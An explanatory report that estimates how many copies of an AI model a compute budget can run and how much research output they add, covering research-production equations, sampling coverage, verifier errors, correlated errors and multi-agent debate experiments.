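# Estimating the research output of many copies of one AI model and the value of a better base model

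## What is being estimated and the terms it needs

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions or sometimes trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Training can take months on a large cluster of chips. Anyone with the weights can then load them onto suitable hardware and run the model as many times at once as the hardware allows. The *base model* is the trained model whose weights all these runs share. (Many researchers use the term only for a model before fine-tuning, but the wider sense is more useful for counting AI researchers.) A *copy* is one running instance, with its own task and context, meaning the text it has read and written so far.

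Companies that build AI models increasingly use copies of them to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside these companies, and that the leading companies aim to automate the rest of the research. Such a company can run more copies of its current model, or it can spend on a better model and upgrade every copy at once. Comparing these options takes some care because the copies' research output is much harder to determine than their number.

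### Why copies are cheap and improvements reach all of them

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, roughly estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model at that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The laboratory therefore trains the model once, and each further copy needs only the chips it runs on. New copies also need no induction period. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by the economist Phil Trammell, points out that they can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of schooling.

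Improvements spread in the same way. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes its model better at working out why a training run failed. It trains the model once and replaces the old weights, and every copy it starts from then on is better at the job. When a human engineer takes a course in the same skill, each of her colleagues still has to take the course or learn from her. Training people costs more the more people there are, while changing the weights costs the same for ten copies as for ten million. As Chan and colleagues observe, a company can also put an improved AI system back into its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

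Knowledge that a single copy gains while working sits in its context, not in the weights, so other copies don't get it unless the copy writes it down for them or the laboratory trains the model on it. Because the copies share weights, they share faults as well as skills. Trammell notes that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across instances, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

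### Number, speed, quality and output

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave probably the best-known description of such a population in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This description includes three quantities. The *number* is how many copies run at the same time. *Speed* is how much each copy reads, thinks and writes in an hour. *Quality* is how good the work is, and it includes *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

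All three are inputs. *Research output* is the amount of useful results the population produces in a given time, and no combination of the inputs guarantees it. Tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), lines of code and finished papers are poor measures of it, since a population of copies can produce any amount of them without finding anything new.

The number of copies alone is an unreliable measure of research output, because a laboratory can trade it against the speed and quality of each copy's work. If the laboratory halves the compute that a copy needs, it can run twice as many copies or make each one faster. It can also let each copy think for longer, which improves quality but reduces speed. Forethought considers the possibility that the first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second.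 Ten million copies would then do the cognitive work of a few thousand experts, so it would be true but badly misleading to say that the laboratory had "ten million AI researchers".

The inputs are also not interchangeable once the laboratory has them. If each step of a ten-step proof needs the result of the one before, a copy that runs twice as fast finishes the proof in half the time. Adding a second copy at the old speed doesn't shorten the chain, though that copy could check finished steps or try another route to the same theorem. Quality is also hard to replace with numbers. Chan and colleagues allow that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

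Estimates often hide these differences by converting everything into human researchers. Chan and colleagues, for example, estimate that a single large developer could run a workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, assuming expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The result still measures the effort going in.

The number of agents in a run does not show how much the additional agents helped. For the most famous large run so far, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents working concurrently for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics. The futurist Ramez Naam cites this announcement in an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. The announcement does not establish what the last 5,000 agents contributed, or whether 500 would have solved the problem in a month, and Naam is right to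 insist that someone has to measure this separately.

### Why two teams can produce one result

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice as much research output, whereas a company that builds a second factory identical to its first makes at least twice as many cars. Trammell attributes the difference to ideas being *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Once one team finds a better training algorithm, everyone can use it, so a second team that finds the same algorithm adds almost nothing, except perhaps some confidence that the result is right. Extra researchers, human or machine, speed up research only to the extent that they can divide it into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

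Because copies of one model have the same weights, they will often lean towards the same ideas when given the same starting context. This is less of a risk for human teams that have never met, which tend to pursue different directions without coordinating because they differ in training and temperament.

### The equation for research progress

Economists have a standard way to write this down. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who was trying to repair an earlier family of growth models in which more research effort meant permanently faster growth. The record of industrialised economies did not bear that out. In the notation used here the equation is:

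dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, for instance how efficiently AI software turns computing power into results.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, the progress per unit of time.
- R is the research effort at that moment: the number of researchers or copies, adjusted for how good they are.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the *parallel exponent*, the power to which output rises with parallel research effort.
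- β (beta) is *idea difficulty*, which governs how fast further progress gets harder as the technology advances.

The effect of λ is easiest to see by doubling R from 10,000 copies to 20,000:

- With λ = 1, progress becomes 2 times as fast.
- With λ = 0.5, progress becomes 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as fast.

Economists call the shortfall in the λ = 0.5 case the "stepping on toes" effect. λ applies to effort *in parallel*, so adding copies differs from speeding them up. If every copy and every experiment the copies wait for ran twice as fast, a year's work would take six months, and progress would double regardless of λ.

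β determines how the time A takes to double changes when research effort is fixed. If β = 0, every doubling takes the same time, so the technology grows exponentially with no increase in staff. With β = 1, the same effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so if A took one year to go from 1 to 2, it takes two years to go from 2 to 4. Maintaining the original growth rate then requires more and more researchers.

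There is no settled estimate of λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis of human research that found fairly strong diminishing returns to added inputs, which means a λ clearly below 1. Chan and colleagues, averaging fits to three subfields of AI research, use λ = 1.40, with β = 1.01. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, as though each added researcher made the others more productive. That could happen for a while in a young field. But the fits measure research effort by the number of people who published papers, and they cover years in which computing power was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may be due to the extra computing power. It would therefore be rash to use 1.40 to predict what 10,000 more copies would add on a fixed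 stock of chips.

Choosing what to count as A and R is a large part of the difficulty. The open-source chess engine Stockfish is about the clearest case: A is the saving in computing time for the same strength of play, and R can be the number of tests its developers run on proposed changes. Most fields lack such clear measures. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which assumes that researchers make no difference. Since researchers plainly do make a difference, this result reflects the limits of the data.

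The equation also has a problem when the number of researchers is very large, as it could be with AI copies. With any constant λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell calls this implausible and argues that research can absorb only a limited amount of effort at any given moment. Chan and colleagues concede the point about the extreme case, and add that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The equation is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the effect of doubling the number of researchers, but a poor way to estimate the effect of a millionfold increase.

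### What people expect from millions of copies

Amodei described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeated the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this country now had the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems that can do all of AI research to supply the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. To illustrate the possible feedback loop, they use a toy model in which every AI writes one paper a month, so twice as many AIs write twice as many papers. This assumes λ = 1, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

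Naam expects much less. He reads the experiments with groups of agents as showing that added copies solve many problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains on hard problems flatten out quickly. He admits that there is less data than he would like.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Naam accepts that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. Amodei rejects the idea of an instant transformation and lists what would hold his geniuses back, including experiments that have to run one after another. He gives two reasons to expect rapid progress in biology. The first is that many of the big discoveries do not depend on each other, so people could pursue them in parallel, which is an argument about λ. The second is that a tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which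 suggests that skill matters more than the amount of searching. This second reason is an argument for quality and does not support the idea that a larger crowd of ordinary copies would do as well. The remaining dispute is about a single hard research programme that thousands of copies work on together.

### A laboratory with 10,000 copies

A hypothetical laboratory runs 10,000 copies of one base model, all researching how to make AI software more efficient. The inputs are illustrative, although 10,000 is close to the number of copies in the Navier–Stokes run. The laboratory can either double the number of copies to 20,000 by buying more *inference compute*, the computing power that runs trained models, or spend the same sum on improving the base model and stay at 10,000. Its *experiment compute*, the computing power for the copies' experiments, is the same either way.

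If the present research output is 1, doubling the copies raises it to 2^λ, which is 2 if λ = 1, 1.41 if λ = 0.5 and 1.15 if λ = 0.2. By Naam's arithmetic, doubling the output by adding copies alone takes 4 times the input at λ = 0.5 and 32 times at λ = 0.2, so this laboratory would need 40,000 or 320,000 copies.

Whether a low λ favours the better model depends on what the improvement does. An *efficiency improvement* yields more output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already does. If it halves the compute per copy, the laboratory can run 20,000 copies on its old chips, which has the same effect as doubling the copies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats research effort this way, as the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. If an improvement only makes each copy as productive as one and a half old ones, the same exponent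 applies to that gain, so doubling the copies yields more at any positive λ. A *capability improvement*, which lets AI do research tasks it could not do before, is harder to compare with extra copies. On a problem that all 20,000 old copies fail to solve, it may be worth more than any number of them.

The estimate for this laboratory goes in the following order.

1. Count the copies that its inference compute can run, and at what speed.
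2. Estimate what they add when each works alone. This needs the *coverage* (the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves) and the *effective number of copies* (how many fully independent copies would give the same information as the actual, correlated ones).
3. Choose how the copies divide the work and combine their results.
4. Estimate what thousands of them add as a *swarm*, many copies working on one problem at the same time and exchanging results, and from that a plausible range for λ.
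5. Find the steps that more copies cannot speed up, such as experiments that wait for chips or for one another.
6. Convert the better base model into the number of extra copies that would do as much for research output, where such a number exists.
7. Bring in β, and judge whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to reach.
8. Compare the answer with what laboratories report about their own research.

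## Counting the copies a compute budget can run

Counting the copies is mostly division. To write one token, a language model multiplies numbers by its weights and adds up the results, which takes about two operations for every weight involved. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and those are the *active parameters*. This gives a formula for the number of copies:

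copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Chips rarely reach their rated speed when they run a model, because they spend much of the time waiting for data. *Utilisation* is the fraction of the rated speed that the laboratory actually gets. With illustrative inputs, the sum for the laboratory is:

- 1,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each have a rated speed of 10^18.
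- At 10% utilisation, 10^17 operations per second are usable.
- A copy with 10^11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13.
- 10^17 ÷ 10^13 = 10,000 copies.

The chip in this example is roughly an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The other inputs are within the range people use for real systems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that utilisation was around 5% to 30% and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters.

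Epoch AI also compared this kind of calculation with actual use. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated about 20 trillion tokens a day from ChatGPT's message counts, assuming about 4,000 tokens per message and allowing for other customers. The second estimate falls within the first, but this is only weak support for the method because the first range spans a factor of ten.

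### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is memory. While a copy works, the chips store intermediate results (the *KV cache*) for every token in its context, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text before each new word. In the example, ten copies share each chip. An H100 has around 90 gigabytes of fast memory, so each copy could have at most 9 gigabytes even if the weights took up no room. If each context needed 18 gigabytes, the laboratory could run at most 5,000 copies, however much computing power it had left. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how a system whose memory fills up first can be using little of its computing power and little of its memory *bandwidth* (the rate at which chips read from memory) at the same time.

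The formula also counts only the tokens that a copy writes, but agents read far more than they write. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* is a hardware test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. The average input in these sessions is about 27,000 tokens, and the median output is about 150. Most of the input is text from earlier turns, so a system that keeps the KV cache uses more memory but only has to process the new text, instead of all 27,000 tokens, to write the next 150.

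Chips can serve more copies when some of the copies are idle. A copy that starts a six-hour experiment writes nothing while it waits for the result. If the average copy waits half the time, the same chips can serve 20,000 copies, with 10,000 writing at any moment, provided the laboratory can store the contexts of the waiting copies. Two laboratories with identical chips could report counts that differ by a factor of two because only one includes the waiting copies.

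Finally, the 1,000 chips have to be the ones left over for research copies. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how a leading company divides its compute, as part of the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of very rapid AI progress. These shares are guesses, as Dean says:

| Use of compute | OpenAI, 2024 | Leading company, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
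| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running research copies | 1% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

Dean keeps the share of compute for research copies at 6% because running more copies would leave too little compute for experiments. At that share, a laboratory with 1,000 chips for its copies would have nearly 17,000 chips in total.

### Trading number against speed

According to the formula, halving the speed doubles the number of copies, so the laboratory could run 20,000 copies at 25 tokens per second or 5,000 at 100. In practice, raising the speed reduces the number of copies by more than this. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and *batching* lets one reading serve many copies at once. But in a large batch, each copy has to wait while the chips read every copy's KV cache. Running copies faster therefore requires smaller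 batches, and a small batch leaves most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Dean works out two extremes for running a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 of the very large chips that the forecast predicts for 2027. Each chip has the computing power of about 100 H100s.

- *Many slow copies.* Each chip holds its own set of the weights and has 11 terabytes left for KV caches, enough for 440 contexts of 20,000 tokens. Writing one token for every copy in the batch means reading 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. In total there are 440,000 copies.
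- *Few fast copies.* Ten chips share one set of the weights and serve only ten copies. They read 5.3 terabytes per token with ten times the bandwidth, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second. In total there are 1,000 copies.

Each copy becomes 30 times as fast, but there are 1/440 as many copies, so the total falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

The figure of 440,000 is probably too high, because Dean derives it from chip memory alone. By the copy-count formula, that many copies would need about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. The chips supply 10^20 at 16-bit precision and perhaps four times as much with the 4-bit numbers that Dean assumes, so every chip would have to run at its full rated speed. At Epoch AI's 5% to 30% utilisation, the chips could run about 22,000 to 130,000 copies. A careful count is the lowest of the separate limits set by operations,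 memory size and bandwidth.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) directly measures the trade-off between the speed of each agent and the number of agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on several systems and set minimum speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. At each speed, it added simulated agents until the system could not keep up. Nvidia's newer generation of chips served far more agents than the one before, and different software settings on the same hardware also changed the results significantly.

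Memory and communication between chips have improved along with raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only operations would have missed much of the increase in capacity.

Making each copy faster is harder than adding copies. Epoch AI's analysis of serving costs found that the speed of a model rises only with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the bandwidth. Speed also falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with four times as many parameters runs about half as fast. Both rules apply to models that use all their weights for every token.

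### Converting tokens into human working time

Comparing copies with human researchers requires choosing how many tokens count as an hour of human work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models write roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, and it tried two methods of converting that total into human labor.

The first method assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output equals the work of 80 million people. The second method uses tasks from METR, which compares AI systems with skilled people on tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

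If the illustrative laboratory's 10,000 copies run without a break, they produce 43 billion tokens a day. An estimate based on human thinking speed equates this to the daily work of 180,000 people, while one based on the METR tasks gives between 5,400 and 54,000.

Neither method is very reliable. The first assumes, without good reason, that a token of a model's reasoning is worth the same as a token of human thought. The second measures software tasks, and the rate can differ considerably for other work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from human thinking time. There is also no conversion rate for a task that the model fails however long it works.

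Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of using tokens. Epoch AI takes the brain's computing power to be about 10^15 operations per second, which gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, a seventieth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The method relies on the brain figure, which is very uncertain.

Claims about speed have the same problem. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second is six times as fast as a person by the thinking-speed method. Based on the METR tasks, the same copy takes between about half an hour and five and a half hours to do what a person does in one hour.

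### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

A different way to estimate the number starts from training. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has argued that the compute needed to train a larger model can run many copies of it afterwards. Training on text takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data, while writing a token takes two. The compute that trains a model on D tokens can therefore write 3D tokens. If the training lasts T seconds and each copy writes s tokens per second, then at equal utilisation the same chips can run this many copies:

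copies = 3D ÷ (T × s)

The size of the model cancels out. For example, if a model trains on 10^13 tokens over 100 days and each copy runs at 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, the training chips can run about 270,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate for GPT-4, about 300,000 copies at ten words per second, and Forethought's estimate of hundreds of thousands for a frontier model uses the same comparison. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If a laboratory trains a larger model on ten times as much text and buys enough chips to finish in the same time, those chips can run ten times as many copies, even though each copy needs more computation.

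Utilisation is usually lower for running models than for training them. With Dean's figures of 10% for running and 40% for training, the estimate falls from 270,000 copies to just under 70,000.

Since GPT-4, laboratories have begun to spend large sums on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Dean estimates that this and other post-training took 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and expects the share to reach 95% at the leading company by late 2027. This helps Finnveden's argument, because if reinforcement learning doubles the training compute for a model of the same size, and the laboratory uses twice as many chips to finish on time, it can afterwards run twice as many copies. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of the model writing out attempts, so a laboratory that does it on a large scale is already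 running many copies at once.

Long reasoning, however, reduces how much work each copy does. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens before it answers completes a thirtieth as many tasks per hour, although the chips still run the same number of copies. In Forethought's extreme case of slow reasoning, 10,000 copies would do the work of only a few experts. Longer reasoning also uses more memory, which can reduce the number of copies. Finnveden's argument still holds for the number of copies, but it isn't enough to work out how many researchers they are worth.

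Estimating a company's chip count from its last training run also gives too low a number. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. The company's other chips could run copies too, if it stopped using them for other work.

### Comparing the published counts

Published estimates range from tens of thousands of copies to more than a hundred million, largely because they are counts of different things. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use an example of 30,000 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They stipulate that 30 systems replace each human researcher, rather than deriving the total from a compute budget. This implies a company that had about 1,000 researchers before the replacement and has 900 times as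 much cognitive labour after it.

Dean does start from a compute budget, and forecasts that the leading company will run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of that year. Dean's summary rounds the later figure up to about a million. The early figure has the same problem as the 440,000 figure, because running that many copies would take more than 85% of the chips' rated 4-bit speed. At 10% utilisation, the same chips would run about 35,000 copies.

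Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped worldwide with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both give this figure.

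| Source | Count | Speed or unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Hundreds of thousands | About 10 words per second | Chips that trained one frontier model |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | 30,000 | 30 times human speed | Stipulated |
| Dean | 300,000 to 600,000 | 230 to 430 tokens per second | Bandwidth of 6% of one company's compute, 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million | Human workers | Tokens OpenAI's models write per day |
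| Epoch AI, 2026 | 33 to 171 million | Agents at one time | Memory shipped worldwide through 2027 |
| Anthropic, as reported by Mint | About 30,000 | Agents at one time | Count on one platform, August 2026 |

Anthropic's figure matches Davidson and Houlden's only by coincidence. Davidson and Houlden's systems are by definition as capable as the human researchers they replace, while Anthropic says that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any measured part of the company's research.

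Anthropic's chips could probably run many more than 30,000 agents. With the illustrative inputs, 30,000 agents need 3,000 H100s, or 30,000 H100s if Claude has ten times as many active parameters. Dean estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 360,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and its spending has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Long contexts may take up far more memory than this calculation allows for. If they don't, something other than chips is limiting the number of agents, perhaps how much work Anthropic's staff can usefully assign and check.

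The agents probably also spend a lot of time waiting for tools, experiments or people, unless Claude reasons at great length before each decision. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds, long enough to write 4,000 tokens at 50 per second. The coding agents in Artificial Analysis's test typically write about 150 tokens per turn.

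Varying one input at a time for the illustrative laboratory shows roughly which matters most. Utilisation of 5% to 30% gives between 5,000 and 30,000 copies, and 300 billion to 50 billion active parameters give between about 3,300 and 20,000. Speeds of 180 to 20 tokens per second give between about 2,800 and 25,000, though the real number at 180 tokens per second would be lower because small batches waste capacity. Speed therefore affects the number of copies most. The conversion from tokens to human researchers has an even larger effect on the final estimate, since the same 10,000 copies can be equivalent to anywhere from 5,400 to 180,000 people.

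## Estimating what copies add when each works alone

If each copy has its own task, 10,000 copies finish about 10,000 times as many tasks as one copy. The estimate is harder when many copies attempt the same problem without seeing each other's work. The value of the extra attempts then depends mostly on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

### Problems with a reliable check

A proof assistant, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can pick the one valid proof out of 10,000 attempts. Let p be the probability that a single copy solves a problem. One copy fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent copies all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

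coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/10,000 and N = 10,000, the probability that every copy fails is 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37, so coverage is 63%. The copies produce one correct answer on average, but sometimes they produce two or three and sometimes none. The benefit of doubling the copies depends on p:

| p | Coverage with 10,000 copies | Coverage with 20,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
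| 1/10,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1% | 2% |

Doubling the copies roughly doubles the chance of solving a problem that is very unlikely to be solved, and adds almost nothing for an easy one. If the laboratory has 10,000 equally valuable problems with p = 1/10,000, it can expect to solve one by giving each copy a different problem, compared with 0.63 if all the copies attempt the same one.

Now suppose that half the problems have p = 0, perhaps because they need a technique the model never comes up with, and the other half have p = 1/10,000. Coverage is then 32% with 10,000 copies and 43% with 20,000, and no number of copies can take it past 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that in general coverage approaches 1 minus the share of problems with p = 0. Strictly speaking, a model that chooses its words at random could write any text, but a p of 10^−30 is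 in practice the same as 0.

### Why the last problems take so many copies

Real sets of problems vary in difficulty. After N attempts, the problems the copies haven't solved mostly have a p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, below about 1/N. The unsolved share shrinks more slowly when more problems have a very small p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to N^(−α), which is a *power law*.

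For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(N + 1), so α = 1 and doubling the copies roughly halves that share. With α = 0.3, doubling the copies cuts the unsolved share by only 19%, and halving it takes ten times as many copies.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted this slow rise with the curve coverage ≈ exp(aN^b), where a and b are constants for each model and set of problems. Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes but were shifted along the logarithmic scale of attempts, so a stronger model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor to reach the same coverage. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that although the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, the average over problems follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p follows one near zero.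 *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a shorter derivation that assumes a perfect checker.

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the logs from 2024, which contain 10,000 attempts per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year, was right in 27% of its attempts at the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. If every problem had p = 0.27, 13 attempts would have given 98% coverage, but measured coverage was only 98% even after 10,000 attempts. The much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right in 48% of its attempts and also ended at 98%, so on this benchmark repeated attempts made up for a weaker model. However, the check compared final answers with a key, so a lucky guess would have passed.

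### When the check makes mistakes

Bay and Yearick point out that few fields have a sound and general check. Software tests cover a finite number of cases, and a model trained to score answers can give a wrong one a high score.

When correct answers are rare, even a small error rate in the check can make most accepted answers wrong. Suppose p = 1/10,000 and the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. The laboratory's 10,000 copies then produce about one correct answer that passes and 100 wrong ones. With 20,000 copies, it gets about two correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so an accepted answer still has only a 1% chance of being right. To make the extra copies useful, the laboratory needs a check that accepts bad answers at a rate well below p, or a stricter second check for everything that passes the first.

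Choosing the answer with the highest score has the same problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models this case by drawing the scores of correct and incorrect answers from two different distributions. If both are bell curves of the same width, a single correct answer among 10,000 has to score nearly four standard deviations above the average wrong answer to come first even half the time, because the highest of so many wrong scores is itself far above average.

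### Answers that the copies can only average or vote on

Researchers have to make many judgements that they cannot check at the time. Suppose all 10,000 copies estimate how much compute a new training method would save, and the laboratory takes the average. Each copy's error has a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. Averaging removes the individual parts but leaves the shared one.

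Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, and σ² the variance of one copy's error. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For fully independent copies it would be σ²/N, and comparing the two expressions gives:

effective number of copies = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. With ρ = 0.01, the laboratory's 10,000 copies are equivalent to 10,000/100.99, or about 99 independent ones. Doubling them to 20,000 adds only about half an independent copy, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 100.

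This limit applies to averages, and Bay and Yearick warn against applying it to coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They analysed five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. For a given problem, the correlation between attempts within a session was about 0.0007, so the attempts were practically independent. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, each extra attempt improves the chance of finding one, but averaging more attempts doesn't remove the bias they all share from the model.

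Voting fails in a similar way. Adding copies makes the model's most common answer more certain to win, even when that answer is wrong. In the same 256-attempt sessions, at least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on 45%. The vote's accuracy hardly improved after about 64 attempts.

### The Ringelmann law

In Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, each person contributed less as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar pattern in groups of AI agents. Instead of a fixed ρ, they let the correlation change with the size of the group:

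ρ = cN^(−γ), so the effective number is N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−γ))

(They write β for the exponent, but this report uses γ because β already stands for idea difficulty.) The constant c sets the level of the correlation, and γ determines how fast it falls as the group grows. If γ = 0, the effective number can never exceed 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows in proportion to N^γ, and if γ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

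The core experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in groups of up to 30. The tasks were 724 difficult four-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and 198 graduate-level science questions with four choices (GPQA). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the *debate* condition the agents saw one another's answers, in *self-correction*, each saw only its own, and in a control condition they saw answers to unrelated questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective number from how widely the answers were spread, so it was 1 if all the agents agreed and N if they all differed. The fitted values of c and γ for Qwen2.5-7B were:

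| Task | First answers, no revision | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.93, 0 | 0.85, 0 | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.65, 0 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.27 |
| GPQA | 0.86, 0 | 0.81, 0 | 0.78, 0.01 | 0.53, 0 |

Thirty debating agents were worth 1.1 independent ones on MMLU-Hard, 1.8 on GSM-Hard and 1.2 on GPQA. When the agents did not see one another's answers, thirty were worth 6.1 independent ones on GSM-Hard. The same equation fitted 44 combinations of model, task and condition, including groups of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Values of c and γ estimated from groups of two, three and five agents predicted the effective number in groups of up to 30, with average errors of 5% to 12%.

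Stronger models had lower ceilings. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, c in debate rose to 0.96 on MMLU-Hard, 0.77 on GSM-Hard and 0.97 on GPQA. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, c reached 1.00 on MMLU-Hard.

Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in equal numbers lowered c in debate to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, 0.35 on GSM-Hard and 0.56 on GPQA, which raised the implied ceilings to 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8. The mixed groups of 30 reached only 1.3, 2.3 and 1.3. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that mixing models is the only change they tested that gets past the ceiling. Their table supports this less clearly, because showing the agents unrelated answers lowered c on GPQA slightly more than mixing did.

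These numbers are poor measures of research output. On a four-choice question the effective number cannot exceed four, however many agents answer, so part of the ceiling comes from the way Bertalanič and Fortuna measured it. Agreement is also harmless when the agents agree on the right answer, and Qwen3-8B was right 87% of the time on its own. But more worryingly, 48% of the GPQA debates among 30 agents ended with all of them giving the same wrong answer.

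More varied answers were not necessarily more accurate either. On GSM-Hard, votes on the agents' first answers stayed about 10% accurate as the number of agents grew from two to 30, even though the answers became more varied. Revising raised accuracy to between 26% and 28%, and it made little difference whether agents saw their own answers or those of others. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents were right or wrong together, instead of how many different answers they gave. By that measure, every revision condition had a ceiling below two.

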